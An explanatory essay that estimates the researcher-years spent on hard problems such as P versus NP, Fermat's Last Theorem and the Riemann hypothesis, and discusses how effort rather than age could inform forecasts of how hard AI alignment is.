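# Estimating the researcher-years spent on historically hard problems, and what they imply for AI alignment

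## Why years open are a poor measure of difficulty

People usually describe a hard problem by its age, the number of years from its first clear statement to its solution, or to the present if it is unsolved. Another measure is effort, the research time people have spent on the problem, which can be much larger or smaller than its age suggests.

Two problems can occupy researchers for a similar number of years and take very different amounts of work. Rocketry took 69 years to get from the rocket equation of 1903 to the last Apollo flight in 1972. The P versus NP problem, which Stephen Cook framed in 1971, was still open 55 years later. It asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also a problem that a computer can solve quickly. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) puts the work behind Apollo at roughly 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years and the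 work on P versus NP so far at 3,000 to 6,000. These are loose estimates that a language model compiled for the essay. But even if the Apollo figure were ten times too high and the P versus NP figure ten times too low, Apollo would still have taken more than five times as much work.

A problem's age is a misleading measure of its difficulty because the problem gets older whether or not anyone is working on it. Squaring the circle with compass and straightedge was an open problem from antiquity until 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible, but mathematicians surely didn't work on it in every one of those years. Neglect is common in current mathematics too. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who with colleagues used AI on a large batch of problems in 2025, says that an expert in the right area could have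 reached any one of their results in a few months. If he is right, those problems were still open because no such expert had spent a few months on them. Terence Tao told the magazine that AI models are good at combing long lists of problems for easy ones, which people find tedious and thankless.

The research group Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty when AI systems began to solve problems from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because it was hard to tell how much effort humans had already put into them. A problem that has been open for fifty years can be one that professional mathematicians tried and failed to solve, or one that three people once looked at over a weekend. To make such results easier to judge, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project built a set of open problems of the first kind.

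### The basic terms

A *researcher-year* is one researcher working full time for one year, or two researchers each working half time for a year. Many sources call this a "person-year".

*Full-time equivalent* (FTE) is the number of people working on a problem, each counted by the share of their working time they spend on it. Ten people who each spend a fifth of the week on a conjecture make two FTE. *Cumulative effort* is the total researcher-years spent on a problem up to a given date, so two FTE sustained for thirty years come to sixty researcher-years.

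In forecasting, a *reference class* is a set of past cases used to judge a new one, as when someone estimates the prospects of P versus NP by looking at other famous conjectures. A *prior* is the probability a forecaster starts from, before weighing evidence about the particular case. If half of the conjectures in the reference class were solved within a century, a natural prior for the next one is a 50% chance of a solution within a century. That prior is useful only if years are the right unit for measuring difficulty.

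### AI alignment and Olah's scale

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, including in situations that nobody can check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) divides it into overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that its good behaviour carries over to cases outside the tests. Hubinger leads an alignment team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

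People ask how long alignment will take because they fear that developers will build systems far beyond human ability before the work is finished. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Hubinger and Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, both think the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than humans, still lies ahead. The size of the problem also affects how to respond. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding, since Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, which a willing society could pay again. The essay also argues that if there were clear evidence that alignment resembles P versus NP, or is impossible, the only rational course would be to pause AI development.

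Much of this argument refers to a diagram that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted in 2023. Its horizontal axis is the difficulty of alignment, with marks labelled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Above the axis, Olah sketched how different camps spread their belief across these difficulties. The diagram illustrates the range of scenarios in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*. When a reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, Olah answered that its staff's views averaged out to something near "a uniform prior over possibilities", which gives easy and hard scenarios roughly equal weight, and that they had little evidence so far to change this.

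The labels look like points on a scale, but it is unclear what the scale measures. One possibility is the amount of work. A commenter on the post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* read it this way and suggested relabelling the axis in person-hours, with no implication that the work would resemble steam engineering.

Others use the same labels to describe the kind of work required. Hubinger puts alignment in the trivial or steam-engine range if researchers need only train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks the Apollo range is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP. He bases these views on what researchers can observe and test, not on headcount. The steam-engine post uses its label to describe trial and error. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up on improving it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built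 a steam vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later inventors could learn from both. If a first failure with a superintelligent system were fatal, the post argues, a problem needing no more work than the steam engine could still kill everyone. The danger in that case depends on how many attempts people get, which a total of person-hours doesn't measure.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* roughly estimates that solving P versus NP would take about the same range of effort as two centuries of steam-engine safety work, and far less than Apollo. Olah's diagram nevertheless places P versus NP above Apollo, and it also includes "Impossible", which is not an amount of work. The essay concludes that the scale tracks the amount of work up to Apollo, and beyond that tracks how much a solution depends on a new way of thinking that more money and staff cannot easily produce.

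*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) tries to clarify the scale but keeps its ambiguity. It defines difficulty as the "degree of complexity and effort" needed to align a system well enough, then ranks ten levels by which technique would suffice. The lowest level needs hardly any special training, higher ones need human feedback and then tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, level nine requires abandoning deep learning, and at level ten alignment is impossible. The ranking is only ordinal, and its author allows that a higher-ranked technique could need less research than a lower-ranked one, so a reader who knew the right level still would not know how many researcher-years it required.

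### How long remembered conjectures last

Forecasters have no agreed measure of effort, so they have usually started from how long problems stay open. The standard source is *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), a small study for AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence relevant to forecasting AI. The group gathered the conjectures it found referenced on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

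Averaging the waits of the solved conjectures would make mathematics look too quick, because the most stubborn problems would be missing. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that also draws on the unfinished cases. It estimates the fraction of conjectures still open at age *t* as

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of conjectures in the data that were still open just before age *t*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ is the number that mathematicians resolved at that age. If 100 conjectures reach the age of fifty unsolved and two fall at that age, the running fraction shrinks by 2%. A conjecture posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 counts among the open ones up to the age of thirty and then leaves the calculation, without ever counting as solved.

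An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100, fitted the result closely. That half-life implies that an open problem has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year, or roughly 6% in a decade. In an exponential model, this chance doesn't depend on how long the problem has been open, so a conjecture posed two centuries ago is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week.

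Bergal acknowledges that the sample is biased toward conjectures that people remember. An old conjecture may be more likely to be on the list if someone solved it, which would make waits look shorter than they are. Especially hard conjectures may become notable for being hard, which would make waits look longer. Very recent solutions may be over-represented, and the last hundred years of the curve rest on few data points. In the comments on NunoSempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice*, a reader of the AI Impacts list reported finding no conjecture with a proof dated between 2014 and 2020, which seemed odd. If the 2020 update missed some proofs, the true half-life is shorter than the estimate.

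Bergal suggests that the figure for mathematical problems may inform a prior for how long open theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that the two kinds of problem are alike. This is a *time-based prior*, one that depends on how many calendar years a problem has been open. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes another, a model by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as one attempt at building artificial general intelligence, with a constant but unknown chance of success. NunoSempere applied a simple rule of the same family, Laplace's rule of succession, to 206 open conjectures. After *n* years without a solution, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of one in the next year.

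Knowing how long a conjecture has been open does little to settle its chance of being solved soon. For a problem that has been open for twenty years, Laplace's rule gives a 4.5% chance of a solution in the coming year, and the AI Impacts curve gives 0.6%. These estimates differ more than sevenfold, though both methods use only dates as evidence.

Dates still have some advantages. NunoSempere considered modelling the number of mathematicians and the apparent hardness of each conjecture, but judged this tricky and sometimes ambiguous, while a rule based on age alone is simple and perhaps more robust. It is also easy to look up when a conjecture was posed, whereas nobody recorded how much time researchers spent on it.

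The weakness of these simple rules became clear in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on November 20 with the company's internal AI models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of other open problems within a few months. Both rules would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being proved that year. One proof at such odds could easily be chance, but a cluster of them is hard to reconcile with a yearly chance that stays constant or declines slowly. The amount and kind of labour going into the same problems had changed. Human labour has also changed, though more gradually. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and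 Sornette (2012) concluded that growth in the number of mathematicians essentially hides the true distribution of waiting times.

### From years to researcher-years

The obvious repair is to count the work. For a problem posed in year *t*₀, the cumulative human effort up to year *T* is

$$E(T) = \sum_{t=t_0}^{T} N_t \times a_t \times f_t$$

Here *N*ₜ is the number of people in the field in year *t*. The *attention share*, *a*ₜ, is the fraction of the field's research time spent on this problem. The last factor, *f*ₜ, is the fraction of working time that people in the field spend on research rather than teaching, administration and other duties.

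If a field has 1,000 people who spend half their working time on research and give 1% of that research to one conjecture, the conjecture receives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 researcher-years every year, or 250 over fifty years if nothing changes. A second conjecture in the same field, open for the same fifty years but given 0.1% of the research, has received 25. Years open doesn't capture this tenfold difference, because age determines only how many yearly terms are in the sum.

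All three inputs are hard to measure, and because they are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each input is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent and typically threefold, the product is typically off by a factor of nearly seven. An estimate that rough can distinguish five thousand researcher-years from three million, but not from fifteen thousand.

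## How the growth of a field changes the count

Most fields have far more people now than they had a century ago, so recent years add much more to the cumulative effort than early ones. If effort has grown steadily, the growth rate and the present effort on the problem are enough to estimate the total, without a headcount for every past year.

### Steady growth

Let *R* be the effort now going into a problem, in researcher-years per year, and suppose that this effort has grown at a continuous rate *g*. Then *s* years ago it was *R*e⁻ᵍˢ, and a problem that has been open for *A* years has received

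$$E = \int_0^A R e^{-gs}\,ds = \frac{R}{g}\left(1 - e^{-gA}\right)$$

For an old problem, the exponential term is close to zero and the total is close to *R*/*g*. Work from more than *h* years ago makes up a fraction e⁻ᵍʰ of that total. The fraction is one half when *h* = (ln 2)/*g*, which is also the time yearly effort takes to double.

Astronomy provides a realistic rate. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) reports that the number of authors worldwide grew by 4.3% a year, doubling in 16 years. If the effort on an old problem has grown at that rate, all the work ever done on it comes to about 23 years of work at today's level, and half of it falls in the last 16 to 17 years. At 1% growth the limits are 100 years of work at today's level and 69 years for the most recent half. A problem open for 150 years hasn't reached those limits, so it needs the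 full formula:

| Growth of yearly effort | Total effort over 150 years, in years at today's level | Length of the recent period containing half the work | Share of the work from the first 75 years | Total for a problem open 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 75 years | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 78 | 49 years | 32% | 39 |
| 2% | 48 | 32 years | 18% | 32 |
| 4.3% | 23 | 16 years | 4% | 21 |

If ten FTE work on the 150-year-old problem today, it has received about 230 researcher-years at 4.3% annual growth and 780 at 1%. At the higher rate, the problem's age hardly affects the total. A 50-year-old problem that also has ten FTE today has received only about 12% less work.

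Two conjectures show the size of the effect. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960 with their dates. The Heawood conjecture, about colouring maps on surfaces such as a doughnut, was open from 1890 to 1968. The Weil conjectures, about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems, were open from 1949 to 1973. The Heawood conjecture was open more than three times as long, but if both problems had occupied the same constant share of a discipline's researchers, and the discipline grew at 4.3% a year, it would have taken only about 20% more work.

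Faster growth makes past work matter even less. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* assumes that the number of AI researchers will grow by 11% a year until 2036. In a field that has grown steadily at that rate, all past work equals about nine years of work at the current level.

### How fast research has grown

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price claimed in 1963 that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive (*Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*). He also claimed that a young scientist will find at the end of a normal career that 80 to 90% of all scientific work to date took place during it (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). This second claim follows from the arithmetic above. Price thought that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years, so a 45-year career spans three doublings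 and contains seven eighths of the work.

In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend rechecked the claim using counts of new PhDs. He assumed that scientists get the degree at 27 and die at 80, and also arrived at 90%, with the doubling time now about 18 years. His data cover five countries, and for most of them he had to extrapolate backwards from 1999. "Alive" includes the retired, so the figure overstates the share of all scientists who are still working.

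Price expected the growth to level off, noting that another century of it would produce more scientists than people. Once growth stops, each year adds the same amount of work to the total, and the share done in recent decades begins to shrink.

Most measurements of growth since then have counted papers. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases, the longest of which reaches back to the seventeenth century. They found that the cumulative number of publications grew by 4.10% a year overall, doubling every 17.3 years, but a single rate fitted poorly. Growth was 2.87% a year until the end of the Napoleonic wars, 5.62% until 1881, 3.78% through the depressions and world wars to 1952, and 5.08% after that. If the effort on a problem dating from 1876 had followed those rates, its total by 2026 would equal about 20 years of work at the 2026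 level, and 97% of it would have come after 1952.

Milojević, writing for the OECD, found that growth was similarly uneven in one of those databases. It was fastest just after the Second World War, when output doubled in nine years. Part of that surge may come from counting papers rather than research. Bornmann and colleagues point out that research continued during the war, possibly more vigorously, but that secrecy kept it out of the open literature.

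The number of papers can grow because there are more researchers or because each researcher publishes more, but only having more researchers adds researcher-years. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of computer science, separates the two by counting everyone who published at least one paper in a year and calculating the average output per author. For science as a whole, Bornmann and colleagues rely on a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found no overall rise in papers per scientist after adjusting for co-authorship. This suggests that the growth in papers comes mostly from growth in the number of researchers.

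Mathematics fits this explanation well. In *Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research*, Grossman (2002) used the database of *Mathematical Reviews*, which has catalogued most mathematical papers since 1940. The database lists about 10,000 publishing mathematicians for the 1940s and 192,000 for the 1990s, a growth rate of 6% a year. The average author published more papers in the 1990s than in the 1940s, but coauthored more of them. The total number of papers divided by the total number of authors was about three in each of the six decades.

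Grossman's 6% is an average over a long slowdown. His decade totals imply growth of about 9% a year between the 1940s and the 1950s and about 3% between the 1980s and the 1990s. The starting point was also unusually low because the database began in wartime. As a result, half the papers from those sixty years appeared in roughly the last 15, whereas steady 6% growth would have put half in the last 11 or 12. The slowdown may not have lasted. By May 2012 the database listed 625,662 authors, according to the American Mathematical Society's *MathSciNet by the Numbers* (2012), up from about 337,000 at the end of the 1990s. That is growth of about 5% a year, but the author count includes everyone who ever published and depends on what the database covers.

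Changes in a database's coverage can look like changes in the workforce. *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024) describes a break around 1975 in the number of astronomy authors with a recorded affiliation. Membership of the American Astronomical Society shows no break then, so the database was probably missing affiliations from earlier papers. From 1975 to 2022, the number of authors grew by 4.6% a year.

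Estimates based on research spending give a similar growth rate. According to the summary *Ideas are getting harder to find*, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, even as research productivity fell. They measure effort by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Over eighty years, a 23-fold rise is about 4% a year, the same rate Davidson uses for long-run growth in US research and development.

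These sources measure different things, but most of the modern rates fall between 4% and 6%. They are rates for whole disciplines or for science as a whole, and none measures effort on a single problem.

### Waiting times in a growing field

Growth also complicates forecasts that use only dates. In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland, writing in New Scientist, took 18 solved mathematical problems and calculated how long each had remained unsolved. From those times they estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024.

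Readers objected that the sample held only solved problems. A later letter to the magazine argued that a distribution of past waits is a guide to future ones only if the process producing them stays the same, but the number of mathematicians had grown over the centuries and their tools had improved.

Hisano and Sornette used a larger sample of about 160 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, then dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish. Mathematicians had resolved 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012. In the simplest model that fitted the data, each conjecture had a constant chance of being solved of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69. Bergal's median from a similar list was longer, at 117 years.

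They had little confidence in their own model. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year since 1850, close to the growth of world population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. To see why this matters, take the conjectures solved in some particular year. Those that had waited a century date from a time when the field was smaller and posed fewer conjectures, so there are fewer of them to find. If *f*(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times and *a* is the growth rate of new conjectures, the observed distribution is

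$$P(\tau) \propto e^{-a\tau} f(\tau)$$

When *a* is 0.02, the first factor cuts the weight of a hundred-year wait to about a seventh of its weight in a field of constant size. However long the true waits tend to be, growth makes the frequency of observed waits fall at least exponentially with their length, which obscures the true distribution.

Hisano and Sornette also tried three other families of curves and found no significant difference in fit, so the curve's shape could not be determined from the data either. One of the three, a lognormal, had a median of 67 years, almost the same as the exponential's, but it would leave about 10% of conjectures open after three centuries, compared with 5% for the exponential. They also suspected that Wikipedia's bias toward famous problems had left out many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades. They published the journal version under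 a more cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

Their correction allows for a growing supply of conjectures, but it assumes that the waiting time for each one comes from a community of constant size and skill, so it doesn't account for more people working on the same conjecture. World population is also a poor proxy, as they acknowledge, since it grew by less than 2% a year while Grossman's count of mathematicians grew by 6%.

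Hisano and Sornette still offered a best guess of 41% for a solution to P versus NP by 2024, and judged the magazine's 50% rather optimistic. They describe their calculation as combining the 0.01 rate with the growth of the mathematical population. But the 0.01 rate alone gives 41% for the whole period from 1971 to 2024. By 2012, the first 41 of those years had already passed without a proof. With a constant yearly chance, only the remaining twelve years should count, which gives about 11%.

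No solution came in 2024, but a single miss at even odds is weak evidence against the method. The mistake in the 41% is a better reason to doubt it, because that was a mistake regardless of the outcome.

A constant yearly chance also conflicts with another popular rule of thumb, which forecasters call the Lindy rule: a problem open for a time *T* has an even chance of staying open for another *T*. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, compares the two. Under the Lindy rule, an 87-year-old conjecture has a 75% chance of staying open for at least 29 more years. A constant yearly chance of 0.01 that it is resolved gives a slightly lower probability, and the gap widens as the conjecture ages.

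Much of this conflict disappears if the Lindy rule is applied to effort rather than age. A problem that has taken *E* researcher-years would then have an even chance of surviving another *E*. When effort grows steadily at rate *g*, an old problem's cumulative effort doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years, regardless of its age. The effort version of the rule therefore gives the problem a constant yearly chance of being solved, equal to *g*. A rate of 0.01 corresponds to effort growing by 1% a year. If effort on these conjectures had grown by 4.3% a year, half of the old ones still open should have been solved every 16 years, far faster than either study found. Either this version of the rule is too optimistic, or work on famous conjectures has grown much more slowly than the sciences around them.

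### When a problem does not grow with its field

If people keep spending the same fraction of their time on research, the effort on a problem grows at the field's growth rate plus the growth rate of the problem's share of attention. In a field growing at 4.3% a year, a problem whose share shrinks by 3.3% a year gets only 1% more work each year. Using the field's growth rate for the problem means assuming that its share never changed.

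There is reason to expect a problem's share of its field's researchers to fall as the field grows. Price (1965) found that papers at the research front cite one another in clumps, each the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. If these groups stay about the same size, a field grows by adding groups and topics, and the number of people working on an existing problem barely changes. In the extreme case, where that number is constant, a problem open for 150 years has received 150 years of work at today's level, more than six times the estimate that assumes 4.3% annual growth.

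New areas can also absorb people who would otherwise be counted towards old problems. *Mapping Category Theory* (2026) follows a branch of abstract mathematics that went from a few dozen active authors a year before 1960 to over 1,500 today. The branch grew by 5 to 6% a year, about as fast as mathematics as a whole, but few of those people worked on older conjectures in other branches. In a sample of 401 author profiles, Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, found that only 1.75% had number theory as their main area. The most common areas were operations research, statistics and computer science. Growth in those subjects raises the count of mathematicians without adding much work on a conjecture about primes.

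The dates that Hisano and Sornette collected suggest that the effort on each conjecture grew over time. Solutions multiplied at about 3.5% a year and new conjectures at about 2%, as expected if more people had come to work on each one. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, the gap implies that effort per conjecture grew by about 1.5% a year. This is only a rough indication, because solutions take time to start arriving and a list with few old entries would therefore show a similar gap. But it is at least close to the 1% from the effort version of the Lindy rule, so for famous conjectures the 1% and 2% rows of the table may be better starting points than the 4.3% row. Those rows put the total for a 150-year-old problem at between 48 and 78 years of present effort, instead of 23.

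Any steady rate may be wrong for a particular problem, because work can come in bursts. In a comment on *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Ivan Gusev suggested that the chance of solving a problem jumps when a new tool arrives and then falls. Researchers who think this way would join the field in large numbers after each new tool and leave when it stopped producing results.

A burst of work on a problem can make the estimate too high or too low. If ten FTE work on an old problem today, the formula gives about 230 researcher-years at 4.3% growth. But if steady growth over a long period had brought the problem to only one FTE by three years ago, and the other nine all joined then, the true total is only about 53. If instead forty people once spent a decade on the problem and gave up, the formula misses their 400 researcher-years. Dated papers on the problem itself would reveal either burst,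 which the growth rate of the whole discipline would not show.

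## Part-time attention and the question of whose work counts

The calculations for a growing field started from the current effort on a problem, such as ten FTE. Nobody can look that number up directly. A database may list 1,000 people who publish in the right specialty, but it doesn't show how much of their time goes to research, or how much of that research goes to the problem.

### From people to full-time equivalents

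Statistics offices have a standard method for estimating research time. They follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an international guide to measuring research and development (R&D). It defines the FTE of a person or group as

$$\text{FTE} = \frac{\text{hours actually spent on R\&D}}{\text{hours conventionally worked}}$$

over the same period, usually a calendar year. For example, someone with a 40% post who spends 60% of it on R&D, and for only half the year, counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

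By convention, nobody can count for more than one full-time equivalent (FTE) in a year, however long their hours. The OECD also recommends checking whether people below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, contribute enough to include. Its R&D staff totals include technicians and support staff as well as researchers, so a person-year on a large engineering project is not necessarily a researcher-year.

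To apply the formula to universities, statisticians ask academics how they spend their time. Gunnes and Wendt (2025), in *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average"), analysed 11,045 replies from academic staff in Norway. Professors spent 29% of their working time on R&D, 8% on applying for research money and 28% on teaching. Professors of mathematics and natural science spent only 25% on R&D. PhD fellows spent 68%, so the result depends heavily on who is counted. The average R&D share across professors, associate professors, researchers, postdocs and PhD fellows is about 43%, weighted by the number of replies from each group.

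Statistics Norway adds grant applications and part of the time spent supervising students to research time when it calculates national R&D statistics. Long hours also raise the figure. Norwegian professors work 46 to 47 hours a week, and 29% of that is about 13.5 hours, or 36% of the standard 37.5-hour week. The average professor is therefore closer to 0.36 FTE than to 0.29 under the OECD's formula.

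Surveys elsewhere give similar results, with some outliers. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) describes a survey of professors at about 150 of the largest US universities and colleges, 95% of whom reported doing some research. According to *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which uses data from that survey, respondents expected to spend 18.5 hours a week on research, 7.5 on administration and 18.1 on teaching and other work. These hours exclude fundraising, so research made up at most 42% of their expected working time. In Statistics Finland's *Annual working hours of university teachers approaching 2,000* (2005), the figure for university staff was 39%.

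British estimates vary more. A government-commissioned review, reported by Research Professional News, estimated that academics who also teach spend 14% of their working hours on research, and those on research-only contracts just over a third. The review counted supervision, grant writing, peer review and meetings separately, which probably explains part of the gap. An earlier survey of more than 18,000 British academics, covered by Times Higher Education, found that those at the most research-intensive universities spent more than half their time on research.

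Even time that people report as research can include a lot of paperwork. In a 2012 survey of more than 13,000 US principal investigators, respondents said administration took up 42% of their time on federally funded projects, according to Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing*. If a 40% research share included the same proportion of paperwork, only 23% of total time would be left for the research itself.

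All these figures rely on people's own estimates, which many find hard to make. Of the 1,485 Norwegians who started the questionnaire but didn't submit it, nearly 1,000 stopped at the question about how they divided their time. Still, 40% is a reasonable round figure for people active in research, and is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

### From research time to one problem

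The surveys treat research as a single activity, so they don't show what share of researchers' time goes to any particular problem. The best evidence on that share comes from what specialists say about their own work, and it suggests that a problem's fame can be a poor guide to how much time researchers spend on it.

The Riemann hypothesis was among the most famous problems in mathematics and carried a million-dollar prize, but specialists mostly left it alone, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, which appeared before the proof of November 2026. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the magazine that he didn't spend much of his day thinking about it because he had no good idea how to start. The article explains that mathematicians prefer problems hard enough for people to care about but easy enough to offer some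 hope of progress. In Quanta Magazine's *How I Learned to Love and Fear the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, recalls learning over the years not to make it a focus of his research because progress was too hard.

The Collatz conjecture has a similar reputation. It says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematician Proves Huge Result on ‘Dangerous’ Problem*, experienced mathematicians warn younger ones to stay away from it because they may never do meaningful work again.

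Specialists sometimes return to such problems when they have a new technique. In 2024 Maynard and Larry Guth of MIT tightened a long-standing limit on how far the Riemann hypothesis could fail. Scientific American called this the biggest breakthrough on the problem in decades. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told the magazine it was a marginal improvement, and Maynard himself didn't see it as the right direction for a proof. It is unclear how much of Maynard and Guth's time belongs in a count of work on the hypothesis. Kontorovich mentioned hundreds of papers that prove a result by assuming the hypothesis is true. A search for papers that mention it would find all of these, though they weren't attempts to prove it.

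At the other extreme are people who give one problem nearly all their attention. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, in total secrecy according to Prospect's *If you were a mathematician*. Yitang Zhang spent years in relative isolation on the gaps between prime numbers. He proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Experts at a meeting had earlier agreed that it was basically impossible to improve the existing method in the way this result required.

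Thirty-five specialists who each spend 40% of their time on research, and 5% of that on one problem, would take ten years to match seven years of full-time work by one person. Asking a few colleagues about their habits could easily miss someone like Wiles. But his case is famous because he succeeded, and anyone who spent seven secret years on a problem and failed may have left no record.

### Where the count should stop

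In *Can you throw money at the Collatz Conjecture?*, David MacIver recounts his claim on Twitter that $1 billion could probably solve the conjecture within a decade. Ben Gunby disagreed. He argued that mathematicians were probably far from the techniques they needed, and that developing them would mean building tools to build other tools, often in fields with no visible connection to Collatz. After reading more about the problem, MacIver decided that Gunby was right.

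His essay distinguishes the number of mathematician-years in a proof and everything it depends on from the number that people would realistically have to spend to get there. It is easy to conflate the two in a single total. The second number is larger because nobody knows in advance which fields will matter, so people also have to explore equally plausible fields that turn out not to matter.

Both quantities can include *direct work*, which attacks the problem itself, and *enabling work*, which builds tools or theory that a solution later uses. Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much counting enabling work can matter. Fermat stated around 1637 that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles's proof relies on elliptic curves, which have equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *px* + *q*, and modular forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. Mathematicians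 had developed both subjects largely for other reasons.

In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to suspect that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form. Three decades later, Gerhard Frey observed that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that seemed to have no matching modular form. Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that such a curve could not have one. Proving the correspondence for a large class of curves that would include Frey's would then be enough to prove Fermat's theorem. Wiles did this, and Richard Taylor helped him repair the last gap in 1994.

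Wiles and Taylor spent at most about nine researcher-years on the proof. To see how much enabling work could add, suppose that an average of 200 mathematicians worked on elliptic curves and modular forms over the preceding 40 years and spent 40% of their time on research. That makes 3,200 researcher-years. Suppose also that the proof used a quarter of this work, and that an average of ten people worked full time on all other attempts at Fermat's equation since 1900.

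| Work included | Researcher-years added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and Taylor on the proof | 9 | 9 |
| Work on elliptic curves and modular forms that the proof used | 800 | about 800 |
| Other work on those two subjects | 2,400 | about 3,200 |
| Other attempts on Fermat's equation since 1900 | 1,000 | about 4,200 |

These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the choice of boundary can change the total several hundredfold. The second row corresponds to the smaller of MacIver's quantities. The last row is closer to the larger one, though it still leaves out other fields that might have seemed just as promising.

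MacIver guessed that Fermat's theorem took 1,000 to 10,000 mathematician-years from 1900 onwards, or an average of 10 to 100 people working on it full time. He wasn't sure this was realistic, and thought the true figure could be lower because Wiles did so much of the final work alone. The upper end is hard to believe for direct work. If mathematicians have 40% of their time for research, the equivalent of 100 full-time researchers is 250 people who do no other research for nearly a century. The upper end is more plausible if it includes a large amount of enabling work.

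The choice of whose work counts also affects the estimated cost of a research programme. At MacIver's price of $200,000 per mathematician-year, $1 billion buys 5,000 mathematician-years. If the Collatz conjecture needed 10,000, his round figure for Fermat's Last Theorem, it would cost $2 billion. He also considered the possibility that dead ends would raise the requirement to 100,000, which would cost $20 billion at the same price. The full conjecture was still open in September 2026, when ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, listed a new partial result.

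There is a good argument against counting all the enabling work toward one theorem. People studied elliptic curves for many reasons, and later results use the same theory. If a historian counted all the researcher-years spent on that theory toward each result, the combined total would exceed the work people actually did. Dividing the researcher-years among the results avoids this, but there is no obvious rule for how much to assign to each.

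Open problems are also harder to count, because nobody yet knows which work will turn out to be enabling. A careful count made in 1980 of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem would probably have left out most of the theory that Wiles later used. Counting enabling work for a solved problem but only direct work for an open one would therefore make the open problem look neglected. This could happen with AI alignment, since academic research with other aims may bear on it. A fair comparison has to count the same kinds of work for both problems, and direct work is usually the only kind that people can identify before a solution exists.

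### How much the attention share matters

Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists who spend 40% of their time on research, and that neither number changes for 50 years. If *a* is the attention share of one problem, its cumulative effort is

$$E = 1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times a \times 50 = 20{,}000a$$

The table shows the result for three attention shares. The figures in the third column are based on 200 working days a year and an equal division of the work among the specialists.

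| Attention share | FTE on the problem | Days per specialist per year | Researcher-years over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 4,000 |

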